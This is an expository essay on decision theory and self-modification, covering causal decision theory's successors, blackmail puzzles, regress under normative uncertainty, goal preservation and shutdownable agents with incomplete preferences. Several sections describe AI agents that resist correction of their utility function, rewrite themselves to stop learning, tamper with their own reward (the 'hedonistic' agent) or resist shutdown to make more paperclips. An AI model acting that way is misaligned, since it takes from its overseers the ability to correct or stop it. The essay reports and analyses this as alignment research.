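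Suppose someone is about to make an exact copy of a causal decision theorist, an agent that considers only what its acts cause, and have it play a prisoner's dilemma against the copy. Each player must cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0.

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, explain why this agent would rewrite itself. After the copying, each player reasons that its choice can't affect the other's. If the other cooperates with probability p, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1. Defecting is better whatever p is, so both defect and get 1. Before the copying, though, the agent can affect both players, because the copy will inherit its code. If it rewrites itself to cooperate with its copy, both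 will cooperate and it will get 2. Causal decision theory therefore tells it to stop following causal decision theory. (It would do better still if it could defect while its copy cooperated, but identical programs in identical situations can't act differently.)

If the agent misses this chance and both players get another one after the copying, neither will take it, because each now regards the other's choice as independent of its own. The agent wants the same things and maximizes expected utility at both times, but it holds different things fixed when it works out what would happen. Soares and Fallenstein call the combination of an agent's preferences and its way of working out consequences its *optimization target*. A causal decision theorist's target changes over time, and the agent would give something up to prevent the change.

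Suppose an agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) can choose any successor, and makes the choice at noon. According to Soares and Fallenstein, it would build an agent that always does whatever would have been best according to the causal calculation made at noon. Arbital calls this successor "Son of CDT".

The successor cooperates with copies made after noon and defects against copies made before noon. It treats predictors the same way. In Newcomb's problem, the agent may take an opaque box alone or together with a box containing $1,000. The opaque box contains $1 million if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. If the predictor examines the agent's code at one o'clock, the noon decision affects what the predictor finds, so the successor takes only the opaque box and gets $1 million. If the predictor examined the code at eleven, nothing the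 agent did at noon could change the prediction, so the successor takes both boxes and gets only $1,000 if the predictor foresaw the rewrite.

This successor approves itself. Call a complete list of responses to everything that might happen after noon a *plan*, and let V(π) be the causal expected utility of plan π as calculated at noon. The successor follows a plan π* with the highest possible V. Suppose someone offers it a replacement at three o'clock. Accepting would mean following some other plan π′ overall, and the successor still judges plans by the noon calculation. Since π* has the highest V,

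V(π′) ≤ V(π*),

and so the successor has no reason to accept. A causal decision theorist would start a new calculation at three o'clock, holding fixed everything that happened since noon, and might reach a different answer.

The argument assumes that a best plan exists, which wasn't true for Eve, and that a procedure affects the outcome only through what it leads the agent to do. Given those assumptions, revision reaches a fixed point in one step. The argument resembles the proof that UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself, and like that proof it establishes only weak self-approval. The fixed point depends on when the agent revises itself, because an agent that waits until one o'clock will build a successor that ignores predictions made at half past twelve.

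An agent can follow causal decision theory in deciding to abandon it. Meacham's discussion of *binding*, the ability to commit oneself irrevocably to a course of action, helps to explain how. If Eve can bind herself, then binding herself to a finite number of pieces is one of her options, and causal decision theory will lead her to choose it. The theory then recommends everything she does, including the commitment. So a causal decision theorist can approve of following the theory until noon and then stopping, while disapproving of never stopping.

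Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne conclude that a decision theory isn't at fault for bad results if only agents who can't bind themselves suffer them. Meacham rejects this principle and adds that binding doesn't always prevent bad results under causal decision theory. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem made its prediction before the agent was born, no commitment the agent makes can affect that prediction.

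### Blackmail based on old code

Soares and Fallenstein think this last weakness makes the successor unsatisfactory. They imagine a rich AI system and a researcher who can predict its behavior from its code. The researcher can release a virus that will cost each of them at least $150 million unless the system pays $100 million to have it deactivated. The researcher dislikes risk and will release the virus only if the system seems certain to pay.

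A causal decision theorist pays once the virus is out, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher knows this and releases the virus. If the researcher obtains the code after noon, the successor loses nothing. The calculation at noon shows that being an agent that refuses to pay will keep the researcher from releasing the virus, so the successor refuses.

In the version called Retro Blackmail, the researcher has the system's *original* code. The system knows this and still has time to commit to refusing before the researcher decides. But it reasons that the researcher's prediction depends on how the original code behaves, and that nothing it does now can cause that to change. If the prediction is that it will pay, it will face the virus whether or not it commits, so it is better off free to pay. It therefore declines to commit. If it is certain that the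 researcher's simulation of it will decline too, it would even pay up to $49 million to prevent someone else from installing the commitment. Rewriting itself the moment it was switched on wouldn't have helped, because the original code already existed.

Soares and Fallenstein would prefer a system that reasons differently. The researcher simulates the same program that the system runs, so the simulation will reach the same conclusion as the system about whether to commit. If both decide to commit, the researcher will foresee a refusal and never release the virus.

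A causal decision theorist can reply that this treats a choice as if it could affect a simulation that is causally independent of it. On that view, the researcher is rewarding a disposition that it would be irrational to acquire now. Self-approval doesn't settle the dispute, because the successor approves of its cutoff at noon and an agent that refuses all such blackmail can equally approve of its own procedure. The successor looks bad because it loses money, but it regards that loss as unavoidable.

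The successor's cutoff is also unnecessary in some situations. If the agent is sure at noon that nobody has copied it or examined its code, it has no reason to prefer a successor that ignores earlier predictions to one that takes all predictions into account, so it would permit either.

### Uncertainty about how to decide

An agent may also fail to settle because it doesn't know which procedure is right. Suppose a woman is unsure whether to value gambles by their expected utility or more cautiously. She needs a way to weigh the two theories, but she may be unsure which way is right, and also unsure how to weigh the possible ways against each other. In *Metanormative Regress*, Tarsney asks how someone who is uncertain at every level could make a decision.

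One hope is that her uncertainty shrinks as she goes up the levels. In 2021, Philip Trammell proved that it does under these conditions:

1. At each level she gives credence to finitely many theories. Each of them assigns a number to every act in every situation, and all the numbers are on one scale.
2. Each theory is continuous, so a small change in the numbers it takes in makes only a small change in the number it gives out.
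3. The same theory is correct at every level, so she divides her credence in the same way each time.
4. If the theories disagree about an act, its correct value lies strictly between their lowest and highest estimates.

With each level, the lowest estimate rises and the highest falls. Continuity ensures that they don't stall at two different limits, because applying the theories to those limits would bring them closer again. The estimates therefore converge to a single value for each act.

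Trammell's example is a bet with an even chance of being worth 1 or 0. The woman gives a credence of ½ to each of two theories. Under the first, the bet is worth its expected value, ½. The second is more cautious and averages the expected value with the worst case, so under it the bet is worth ¼. At the next level, she applies both theories to an even chance that the bet is worth ½ or ¼. The first gives ⅜, and the second averages ⅜ with ¼ to get 5/16.

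| Level | Expected value | Cautious theory | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 3/8 | 5/16 | 1/16 |
| 3 | 11/32 | 21/64 | 1/64 |

To find the limit, let x be the estimate from expected value and y the estimate from the cautious theory. At the next level they become

x′ = x/2 + y/2 and y′ = x/4 + 3y/4.

The gap x − y shrinks to a quarter of its size each time, while x + 2y never changes. At the first level, x + 2y = ½ + 2 × ¼ = 1. In the limit x and y are equal, so 3x = 1 and the bet is worth ⅓.

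Now suppose she can have ⅓ for certain instead. The two options are exactly equally good, but at every finite level the bet is worth slightly more than ⅓ under the first theory and slightly less under the cautious one, so she would never see the theories agree by going up the levels one at a time. Her estimates approach a fixed point without reaching it, but she can still find it with a few lines of algebra.

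Trammell's other theorem doesn't require continuity or the same theories at every level. The lowest estimate might then rise toward 0.4 while the highest falls only toward 0.6. If so, she asks how to respond to the remaining disagreement, which starts a new series of levels beyond all the finite ones, and another beyond that if necessary. The range can't keep shrinking forever through this longer hierarchy, so it eventually closes to a point, though an agent that thinks one step at a time could never reach the level where this happens.

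### Stubborn theories

Trammell calls a theory *stubborn* if it breaks the fourth condition. Maximin is stubborn because it values an act at the lowest estimate rather than somewhere above it. Suppose a bet has a 99 percent chance of being worth 1 and is otherwise worth 0, and a man has 99 percent credence in expected value and 1 percent in maximin at every level. At the first level, expected value gives 0.99 and maximin gives 0. At the second, expected value gives 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.98, and maximin still gives 0. At level k, expected value gives 0.99ᵏ, so both estimates converge to 0. From level 917 on, both are below 0.0001, so the man should apparently prefer a certain 0.0001 to a 99 percent chance of 1.

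The result would be the same if his credence in maximin were one in a million, though reaching it would take more levels. Trammell finds this deeply counterintuitive but can't rule out stubborn theories completely. In this example the man seems better off never getting near the fixed point. If he stopped after ten levels, his higher estimate would be about 0.90, and he would sensibly take the bet.

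If he also gives some credence to maximax, which values an act at its best case, the estimates don't converge, because maximin keeps the lowest at 0 and maximax keeps the highest at 1. But Trammell notes that the effect of compromise also carries over from one level to the next. If levels without theories like these keep occurring, however rarely, each one narrows the range, and under suitable conditions the estimates still converge.

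William MacAskill described an agent whose uncertainty about how to decide leads it back to the problem it started with. Act Y is better than act X by 1 with probability 18/23, and X is better than Y by 4 with probability 5/23. The agent has credence 18/23 in expected value, which puts X ahead by 2/23, and credence 5/23 in a theory that averages the square roots of the values, which puts Y ahead by 8/23. Suppose that only the relative sizes of these leads matter. Multiplying both by 23/2 then puts X ahead by 1 with credence 18/23 and Y ahead by 4 with credence 5/23. This is the original problem with X and Y swapped. Applying the two theories again swaps them back, and so on forever.

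Trammell replies that the agent can't rescale the numbers at each level. Accepting a theory means accepting that an act is worth the number the theory gives it, so the numbers at all levels share one scale. Trammell also rejects the square-root theory because its verdicts depend on the units used to measure value. The reply seems right if we grant the common scale, but the common scale is one of the assumptions in dispute.

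### Stopping the regress without a fixed point

Tarsney argues that convergence isn't a general solution, because many theories that philosophers take seriously break Trammell's conditions. One is the rule of following whichever moral theory you find most probable, which adopts that theory's estimate and ignores the rest. Another is the rule of choosing the act most likely to be permissible, which doesn't seem to give acts numerical values. Many moral theories also leave some acts unranked. Finally, an agent with unlimited reasoning power should probably give some credence to infinitely many theories, and if their estimates have no upper or lower limit, they may never converge.

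The philosopher Andrew Sepielli has suggested that people may act once they no longer feel uncertain. For example, a guitarist who would not bet his life on what the strings are can still play a chord without hesitating. Tarsney objects that this explains how people manage to act but not why they are entitled to ignore their remaining doubts, and Sepielli largely concedes this.

Tarsney's argument begins with the view that a rule of rationality applies only to people who accept it, or who accept some higher rule telling them how to handle their doubts about it. On that view, if people should have some doubt about the rules at every level, nobody may rationally do anything. Tarsney concludes that at least one rule must apply to people whether they believe it or not.

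One candidate is the true moral theory, but Tarsney thinks an example by Abelard Podgorski shows the problem with this. You find two moral theories equally likely, and can either do nothing, which is worth 0 on both, or press a button that will turn on a red light or a green one. Red is worth 1 and green is worth −2 on the first theory, and these values are reversed on the second. The lights are equally likely, so pressing has an expected value of −0.5 on each theory, which is worse than doing nothing. But suppose you also know that the light will be red if the first theory is true and green if the second is. Pressing is then certain to be worth 1. If the true moral theory applied to you regardless of your beliefs, you would have to do nothing even though you knew that pressing was better.

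Tarsney proposes that the rule that applies to everyone is the *enkratic principle*, which requires people to respond appropriately to their own beliefs about what they have reason to do. Tarsney interprets this as maximizing expected choiceworthiness, where an act's choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for it, but would accept other versions. Someone torn between two moral theories weights the act's choiceworthiness under each by that theory's probability, taking into account any connection between the theories and the facts, and so presses the button. The regress stops because they don't have to settle their doubts about whether this is the right way to weigh theories.

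On Tarsney's view, the regress stops without the person's beliefs reaching a fixed point. A woman might be 90 percent confident that rationality requires her to follow her favorite theory, and Tarsney would still require her to maximize. If she had to choose a procedure for her successor by maximizing, and procedures mattered only for the acts they led to, maximizing would approve itself for the same reason that expected utility theory does. Her belief that maximizing is irrational would not count against it, because Tarsney distinguishes beliefs about what is rational from beliefs about what there is reason to do.

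## How many self-approving procedures there are

An agent that maximizes expected utility may approve of maximizing, but that approval doesn't determine which utility function it maximizes. One agent might value paperclips and another thumbtacks. To count the self-approving procedures, we have to ask whether agents with different goals would keep those goals if they could change them.

### Why a maximizer keeps its goals

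Suppose a paperclip maximizer could rewrite itself to value thumbtacks. It expects to make 1,000 paperclips if it keeps its goal, or 1,000 thumbtacks and no paperclips if it switches. It has to compare these futures while it still cares only about paperclips, so it keeps its goal. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) that AI systems will generally protect their utility functions for this reason.

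A thumbtack maximizer can reason the same way and keep valuing thumbtacks. The argument hardly depends on what the goal is, so it applies to almost every utility function. With only ten possible outcomes, there are 3,628,800 ways to rank them from best to worst, and an agent with any of these rankings would usually want to keep it.

### Three kinds of agent

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned this argument into a theorem and found it holds for only one of three kinds of agent. At each step in their model, an agent acts on the world and chooses either the utility function or the *policy* (its rule for choosing actions) that it will use next. Each step is worth between 0 and 1 and counts for γ times as much as the step before. If γ is 0.9, the highest possible total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

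One example is a chess program that discovers a command for changing its utility function to one that always equals 1. The program expects a total utility of 6 if it keeps playing as it does now. If it used the command, it would have no reason to play well, and it would play so badly that the result would be worth only 1 by its present utility function.

| Agent | Judges the future by | Expects its later moves to come from | Value of keeping its goal | Value of the command |
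|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the utility function it will have then | its present policy | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | its present utility function | its present policy | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | its present utility function | the policy it will have then | 6 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent uses the command because its new utility function will give everything the highest score. It would do so even if it foresaw how its play would change. The ignorant agent overlooks the effect on its later moves, so it is indifferent to the command and may ruin itself by accident. Only the realistic agent has a reason to keep its goal unchanged.

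The main theorem covers realistic agents that can change their policies, including by changing their utility functions. It assumes that the agent's first policy is exactly optimal, that the agent knows what each modification would do, and that neither its utility function nor its beliefs about how the world will respond depend on whether it has modified itself. Under these assumptions, in every situation the agent actually reaches, its current policy does as well by the original utility function as its first policy would have.

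Such an agent may still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its code. It may even adopt a policy that would act badly in situations that never arise. Everitt and colleagues therefore call its behavior "essentially" non-modifying. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, had already proved that an agent would not modify itself at all, but he assumed that it would modify itself only for a strict gain. The later theorem holds however the agent breaks ties.

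A realistic agent is therefore strictly self-approving about acting optimally by its original utility function, whatever that function is. This holds even if its designers got the function wrong, so the agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If the function is supposed to change as the agent learns what people want, the agent may rewrite itself to stop learning, because it judges the later function by the present one.

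In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) deny that rationality requires agents to preserve their goals. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button. She paints on the first day but doesn't press the button, and on the second day she stops painting. Southan and colleagues would say she was never irrational, because by the time she stopped, she no longer had the goal.

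A critic in the paper's online discussion replied that Marian makes a mistake when she decides not to press the button, because she still has the goal at that point and needs the button to achieve it. Southan answered that she can foresee the unpainted wall and consider it irrelevant because she won't care about it by then.

Another participant noticed that the two sides add up Marian's success differently. One scores each day by the goal she has now, and the other by the goal she will have on that day. An agent that maximized the second total would want to switch to very easy goals, as the hedonistic agent does. Southan did not predict that agents would do this, and only denied that abandoning a goal would be irrational. But Marian's approval set depends on which total she uses. If she uses the first, she approves of keeping her goal and rejects losing it.

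### When an agent benefits from changing its goals

Omohundro mentioned three exceptions to goal preservation. In one, an agent's utility is the total time for which the utility function stored inside it is zero. This agent does best by replacing its utility function with zero, so it rejects its own utility function. In another, an agent deletes part of its utility function to save memory. For example, an agent might want one thing if a mathematical conjecture is true and another if it is false. Once the agent proves the conjecture, it can delete the part for the false case without changing what it will do.

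The remaining exception arises when other agents can see what an agent values. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes an AI that promises to reward Alice if she is nice to it. Suppose her help would bring it 10 paperclips and rewarding her would leave it with 3 fewer. Once she has helped, it has no reason to reward her, and she knows this, so she refuses. If the AI visibly rewrites itself to hate breaking promises, she helps and it gains a net 7 paperclips. The AI therefore does better by its original utility function if it adopts a different one.

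These cases don't contradict the theorem, because they break its assumptions. The self-erasing agent's utility depends on how it modifies itself, and so does Alice's behavior.

Imperfect reasoning can also undermine goal preservation. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, studied an agent whose initial choice may fall short of the best available total by up to ε. By step t, its expected loss from that point on, compared with keeping its first policy, can be as large as

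min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1−γ)).

The first term grows because the agent discounts the future. A loss of δ at step t counts for only γ^(t−1) × δ at the start, so a large loss can count for little if it comes late enough. The second term is the most the agent could lose.

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the limit is 0.1 at the first step, about 1 at the 23rd and 10 from the 45th onward. Suppose the agent plans to earn 1 at each of the first 44 steps and then switch permanently to a policy that earns nothing. At step 45 it loses everything it could still have earned, which is worth 10. Discounted to the start, this loss is only 10 × 0.9⁴⁴, or about 0.097, so the agent may accept the plan. This is a worst case, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every imperfect agent behaves this way.

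Other kinds of error don't grow over time. If an agent chooses perfectly but its utility function is off by up to 0.01 at each step, it loses at most 2 × 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.2, whether or not it can modify itself. It keeps its slightly wrong utility function because that function approves of itself, so the error neither grows nor gets corrected. Tětek and colleagues found similar limits for errors in the agent's beliefs and in how much it discounts the future.

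If ε is 0, their result reduces to the theorem for realistic agents, though they say that it holds only with probability 1. Exceptions could therefore occur only after observations with probability 0, and both models give every observation a positive probability.

### Differences that reflection leaves in place

*Reflectively consistent degree of freedom* is Yudkowsky's term for a way in which agents can differ while each approves of itself. Goals are the standard example, as with Gandhi and the paperclip maximizer.

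Yudkowsky thinks that more than one decision theory can also be self-approving. An updateless agent and the successor that a causal decision theorist builds at noon can each approve of how they make decisions, so they won't come to agree just by becoming more intelligent.

Another example is an agent's prior, the probabilities it assigns before seeing any evidence. An agent normally wants its successors to have the same prior, updated on what they have learned. Suppose a stranger asks an AI for five dollars and promises an astronomical reward. If the AI's prior makes the reward unlikely, but not unlikely enough to offset the reward's size, the AI will pay. Its designers may think it gullible, but the bet is good according to the AI's own probabilities.

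Many disagreements come from factual mistakes. Two doctors who both want a patient to recover may prefer different drugs because one has misread a trial, and she will want to change her mind when she finds the error. But the paperclip maximizer could know everything about thumbtacks and still not want any.

### Fixed points and attractors

We also need to know where an agent's revisions lead. An *attractor* is a fixed point that revisions approach from any nearby starting point. Suppose a number x between 0 and 1 describes some feature of an agent, and each revision replaces x with a new value.

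| Revision | Fixed points | First three revisions from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the distance to 1 | 1 | 0.75, 0.875, 0.9375 |
| Leave x unchanged | every number | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
| Square x | 0 and 1 | 0.25, 0.0625, 0.0039 |

If x is the share of arithmetic problems an agent gets right, and each revision removes half of its remaining errors, then each revision halves the distance from x to 1. The agent approaches perfect accuracy wherever it starts, so its designers don't have to get its arithmetic right at the start, as long as it can improve itself in this way.

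Leaving x unchanged is like goal preservation. Suppose x is the share of its resources that an agent wants to spend on paperclips, with the rest going to thumbtacks. An agent that starts at 0.5 stays there, and so does one that starts at 0.9. If a programming error moves the first agent to 0.51, it will approve of 0.51 and won't try to return to 0.5. The starting point and any accidents determine an agent's final x.

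Squaring might describe an agent that trusts its memory to degree x. Each revision squares the agent's current trust, because it has to rely on memory for its reasons for trusting memory. Trust of exactly 1 stays at 1, but trust that starts at 0.99 falls to about 0.98, then 0.96, and after ten revisions is about 0.00003. Both 0 and 1 are fixed points, but only 0 is an attractor. Designers who want such an agent to keep trusting its memory have to start it at exactly 1 and prevent even the smallest error.

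### What could single out one procedure

We can reduce the number of self-approving procedures by counting those that act alike as one. A paperclip maximizer and a faster copy of it would be the same procedure, as would agents whose utility functions differ only in scale. But agents that make paperclips and agents that make thumbtacks would still count separately. Everitt and colleagues point out that when agents can't modify themselves, any policy is optimal for some utility function, such as one that awards 1 whenever the latest action follows that policy. So merging agents that act alike needn't rule out any pattern of behavior.

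This way of counting also assumes that only behavior matters, which is reasonable for many purposes. But a self-approving agent can care about how it reaches its decisions, and such an agent might reject a replacement that behaves identically.

A stronger approach is to look for conditions that force agents to converge. If every revision brings any two different starting points closer together, as halving the distance to 1 does, there can be only one fixed point, because two fixed points would stay the same distance apart. For goals, this would require the paperclip maximizer and the thumbtack maximizer to become more alike as they revised themselves, which realistic agents have no tendency to do.

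Two agents whose estimates each converge can still disagree with each other. In Trammell's example, a woman who started with equal credence in expected value and the cautious theory eventually valued a bet at ⅓. If she had started with 80 percent credence in expected value and 20 percent in the cautious theory, her estimates would have converged to 5/12.

Hedonistic agents could all agree by adopting the utility function that equals 1 whatever happens. But then none of them would care what happened. If we think this is bad, we are judging it by something other than the agents' approval.

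Competition might also produce agreement. Miller and colleagues imagine thousands of AIs competing for scarce resources. Each AI can gain a slight advantage by giving up a little of its original goal and becoming easier for others to deal with. The survivors end up with nearly the same utility function. This wouldn't happen to an AI so powerful that it could ignore the others. If the AIs' goals did converge, we would learn which goals help an agent survive, but we would need a further reason to think those goals were the best ones.

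Designers could try to build agents that defer to people. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes goals that give an agent no reason to resist updates. Such a goal must also give the agent no reason to build successors that would resist updates. Agents with different starting goals could then end up alike if the same person updated them all. A commenter on Yudkowsky's page on degrees of freedom similarly suggested building a system that adopts whatever decision theory and prior people would endorse on reflection. Either way, the designers have to decide whose judgment counts, and people may disagree even after reflecting.

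Finally, we could accept that there are many fixed points and add a rule for choosing among them. Demski's fixed-point decision theory (FixDT) does this for beliefs that affect their own truth. It represents an agent's view of the world as a mapping b, where b(p) gives the probabilities the agent should expect to be accurate if it adopted the probabilities p. Under FixDT, the agent must choose the probabilities with the highest expected utility among those for which b(p) = p.

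Suppose a robot's motor turns on if the robot is confident that it will and stays off if the robot is confident that it won't. Either belief would be accurate. If the robot gains 5 from running the motor and nothing from leaving it off, then under FixDT the robot should believe that the motor will turn on.

The best fixed point may not be an attractor. In an example adapted from Demski, a news network's forecasts frighten depositors, so there are always 5 percent more bank runs than it forecasts. If it forecasts 20, there are 21, and if it then forecasts 21, there are about 22. A forecast of zero would have been accurate and much better for everyone, but each correction moves the network further from it. FixDT would choose zero if the network knew that this forecast would be accurate. Demski doubts that an agent could reliably learn about such fixed points, because an agent at one fixed point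 may never learn from experience that a better one exists.

FixDT can choose between accurate beliefs because the agent already has a utility function. If we used the same rule to choose between utility functions, we would need another utility function to rank them. An agent that ranked them with its own would choose the goals it started with, whether it was Gandhi or a paperclip maximizer.

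## Whether self-approval requires a utility function

Under FixDT, an agent uses its utility function to choose among fixed points. An agent without a utility function might still have a fixed point, depending on how strict the requirements for self-approval are. It is easy to invent a procedure that meets the definition of self-approval without numerical utilities. It is harder to tell whether an agent without a utility function could judge attractive rivals by what they would do and still approve of itself.

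### A rule that permits only itself

The alphabetizer can approve itself without assigning numbers, but only on some menus. A shopping program could do so on any menu if its rule were "Buy the most expensive kettle, and permit a successor only if it follows this exact rule." The program can apply this rule by comparing a successor's code with its own. Whatever else is on the menu, it approves only itself, so R(e) = {e}. The rule therefore passes the weak test, and it passes the strict test for every property it has. This shows that a procedure can approve itself without a utility function.

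This self-approval is trivial to achieve, because adding the same clause to any rule for handling kettles, such as "buy the cheapest kettle" or "throw every kettle away", would make that rule approve of itself. The program would also keep its rule if it learned that expensive kettles explode, because it never considers what its successors will do.

A more interesting agent judges successors by what they would do, using the standards it applies to its other options. Its menu also contains rivals that do better by some of those standards. We can call self-approval *non-trivial* when it meets these conditions. (Satisficers and agents that use maximin don't maximize expected utility, but they still judge outcomes by a utility function.)

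### Attaching a utility function afterward

We could still say that the shopping program has a utility function, which assigns 1 to keeping its rule and 0 to anything else. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will* (2026) points out that a utility function can depend on an agent's whole history of situations and actions, not just on the resources it ends up with. So we can construct one for any agent by assigning 1 to every history in which the agent acts as it in fact does, and 0 to all the others.

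If every possible agent has a utility function in this sense, then we learn nothing about a self-approving agent by saying that it has one. We also can't use such a function to predict what the agent will do, because we have to know that before we can write the function down.

The researcher Lucius Bushnaq suggests giving the claim some content by looking at how long a utility function we need to describe a system, since less coherent behavior needs a longer one. "The number of paperclips" is short, but for an erratic program we might have to list its response to every situation. This is a sensible way to decide which systems to model as agents with goals. But the shopping program passes this test too easily, because the utility function "1 for keeping this rule, 0 otherwise" is barely longer than the rule itself.

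A better approach is to restrict what utility can depend on. For some customers of an ice cream shop, for example, we can't number the flavors so that the customer always prefers the flavor with the higher number.

### Preferences with gaps

If two envelopes each contain $3, you probably don't care which one you get. If one of them had an extra dollar, you would prefer it, so you are *indifferent* between the original two. You may also have no preference between careers as an accountant and a clown, but a slightly higher salary for the accountant might not make you prefer that career. The philosopher Elliott Thornley uses these examples in *The shutdown problem* (2024) and calls the second kind of case a *preferential gap*. An agent's preferences are *complete* if they contain no gaps, and *incomplete* otherwise.

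Completeness is a standard axiom of utility theory, but the game theorist Robert Aumann wrote that "we find it hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint" (quoted in *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation*, 2026). He meant that even an ideal agent might have gaps in its preferences.

No single utility function fits an agent with gaps in its preferences. Suppose a customer has no preference between pistachio and mint, or between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but prefers mint with chips to plain mint. If we give options the same number whenever the customer has no preference between them, both kinds of mint get the same number as pistachio, and therefore as each other, although the customer prefers one. We can instead use several utility functions and say that the customer prefers one option to another only when all of them rank it higher. Nau (2006),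 in *The shape of incomplete preferences*, shows that removing completeness from a standard list of axioms leaves a set of expected utilities instead of one.

Thornley's *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025) proposes building AI agents with gaps in their preferences so that people can shut them down. These agents prefer one possible future to another only if shutdown comes at the same time in both. Suppose a machine that prefers more paperclips to fewer can allow or resist an attempt to shut it down. If it allows the attempt, it makes 1 paperclip and then has a 10 percent chance of surviving long enough to make 2 more. If it resists, it doesn't make the first paperclip, but it has a 90 percent chance of surviving long enough to make the other 2. The expected number of paperclips is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 if it allows the attempt and 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 if it resists, so an ordinary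 maximizer resists.

Thornley's agent compares early shutdowns only with other early shutdowns, and late ones only with other late ones. Allowing shutdown yields 1 paperclip if it comes early and 3 if it comes late, while resisting yields 0 and 2 respectively. Allowing is better in both comparisons, and Thornley proves that an agent of this kind will choose it, given some further conditions. One is that the agent won't give up anything to make one option more likely than another when it has no preference between them. But the design is of little use if the agent would remove the gaps in its own preferences.

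### The argument for closing the gaps

John Wentworth and David Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that self-approval does require a utility function. They imagine that they must share a pizza and can each veto a trade. Together they form an agent with gaps in its preferences, because the pair prefers one topping to another only when both men do.

| Topping | John's utility | David's utility |
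|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

We can lay out their argument as follows.

1. The pair prefers pepperoni to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and either of them.
2. When the pair has no preference, it keeps the pizza it has.
3. It judges each offer separately, without planning for later ones.
4. Before any offers arrive, it can bind itself to accept certain trades, and it can use a lottery to decide which ones.
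5. With the right lottery, binding itself turns some of the chance of mushroom into a chance of pepperoni and leaves the chance of anchovy unchanged.
6. The pair will accept any such improvement.
7. It will therefore go on binding itself until no trio of options like this one remains, and a utility function fits any preferences without such a trio.

Suppose the men are equally likely to hold a mushroom pizza and be offered anchovy, or to hold anchovy and be offered pepperoni. John vetoes the first trade and David vetoes the second, so they keep mushroom or anchovy, which is worth an average of 1.5 to John and 2 to David. If both give up their vetoes, they end up with anchovy or pepperoni, which is worth an average of 2 to John and 2.5 to David, so both gain.

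The lottery matters when one kind of offer is more common. Suppose the men have a 1/4 chance of holding mushroom and a 3/4 chance of holding anchovy, with the same offers as before. If both give up their vetoes, David's average falls from 2.5 to 2.25, so he won't sign. But he could sign a contract under which John gives up his veto outright and David gives up his only if a die lands on 1 or 2. The chance of ending up with anchovy stays at 3/4, and the 1/4 chance of mushroom becomes a 1/4 chance of pepperoni. John's average rises from 1.25 to 1.5 and David's from 2.5 to 2.75.

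If the argument succeeds, an agent with gaps like these isn't in its own approval set, because changing would be better according to all of its utility functions. Wentworth had earlier defended such agents and credits Nate Soares with the objection that changed his mind. He and Lorell admit that it is odd for John and David to think ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade, though that foresight might come from a designer or natural selection instead. They also admit that John and David might disagree about which offers to expect, and then no lottery might suit them both.

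### Plans instead of completed preferences

Thornley rejects the second premise. On his definition, an agent without a preference chooses at random, and he notes that some choices may have no obvious status quo to keep.

Choosing at random doesn't by itself remove the pair's incentive to bind itself. Suppose the two kinds of offer are again equally likely, and the pair accepts each with probability one half. It ends up with mushroom a quarter of the time, anchovy half the time and pepperoni a quarter of the time. If it bound itself to accept every offer, it would still get anchovy half the time, but it would get pepperoni the other half and never mushroom.

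A customer needs a plan to avoid a *money pump*, a series of trades that leaves someone worse off by their own standards. A customer who prefers mint with chips to plain mint, but has no preference between pistachio and either of them, might swap mint with chips for pistachio and then pistachio for plain mint. In the discussion of *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Thornley proposes a rule that prevents this, which is never to choose an option you consider worse than one you have already turned down. Under this rule, the customer refuses plain mint because they gave up mint with chips.

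The philosopher Johan Gustafsson objected that plain mint is no worse than anything still available, so the customer has no reason to refuse it. He also argued that completing one's preferences prevents the loss too, so the money pump is no reason to prefer Thornley's rule. Thornley was arguing only that it is no reason to prefer completion either. In his 2025 paper, he defends making a plan and sticking to it, and argues that if we can train machines to do this, it hardly matters whether philosophers would call it irrational.

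Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) rejects the third premise instead. Petersen's agents compare whole plans. At each point they consider the acceptable plans still open and choose one that they did not earlier rank below any of the others. Petersen proves that these agents never accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain, even in many cases where the outcome is uncertain. If John and David decided this way, then before any offer arrived they would reject the plan to veto both trades, because each man expects less from it than from accepting both. They would get the gain without changing their preferences.

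Wentworth replied that once such an agent has picked a plan, it acts as if its preferences were complete. Petersen's essay had already discussed a similar worry with the example of a mule that can't compare hay with water. Once the mule starts walking toward the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it still chose its direction arbitrarily. Petersen also answered Wentworth that an agent that picks one of two incomparable options might pick the other if it faced the same choice again. Petersen then considered how discovering new options can force an agent to treat some incomparable options as ranked. Suppose an agent's options fall into five groups, and it can compare options within each group but not between groups. If these comparisons are transitive and chance plays no part, there will always be at least five options among which its choice remains arbitrary.

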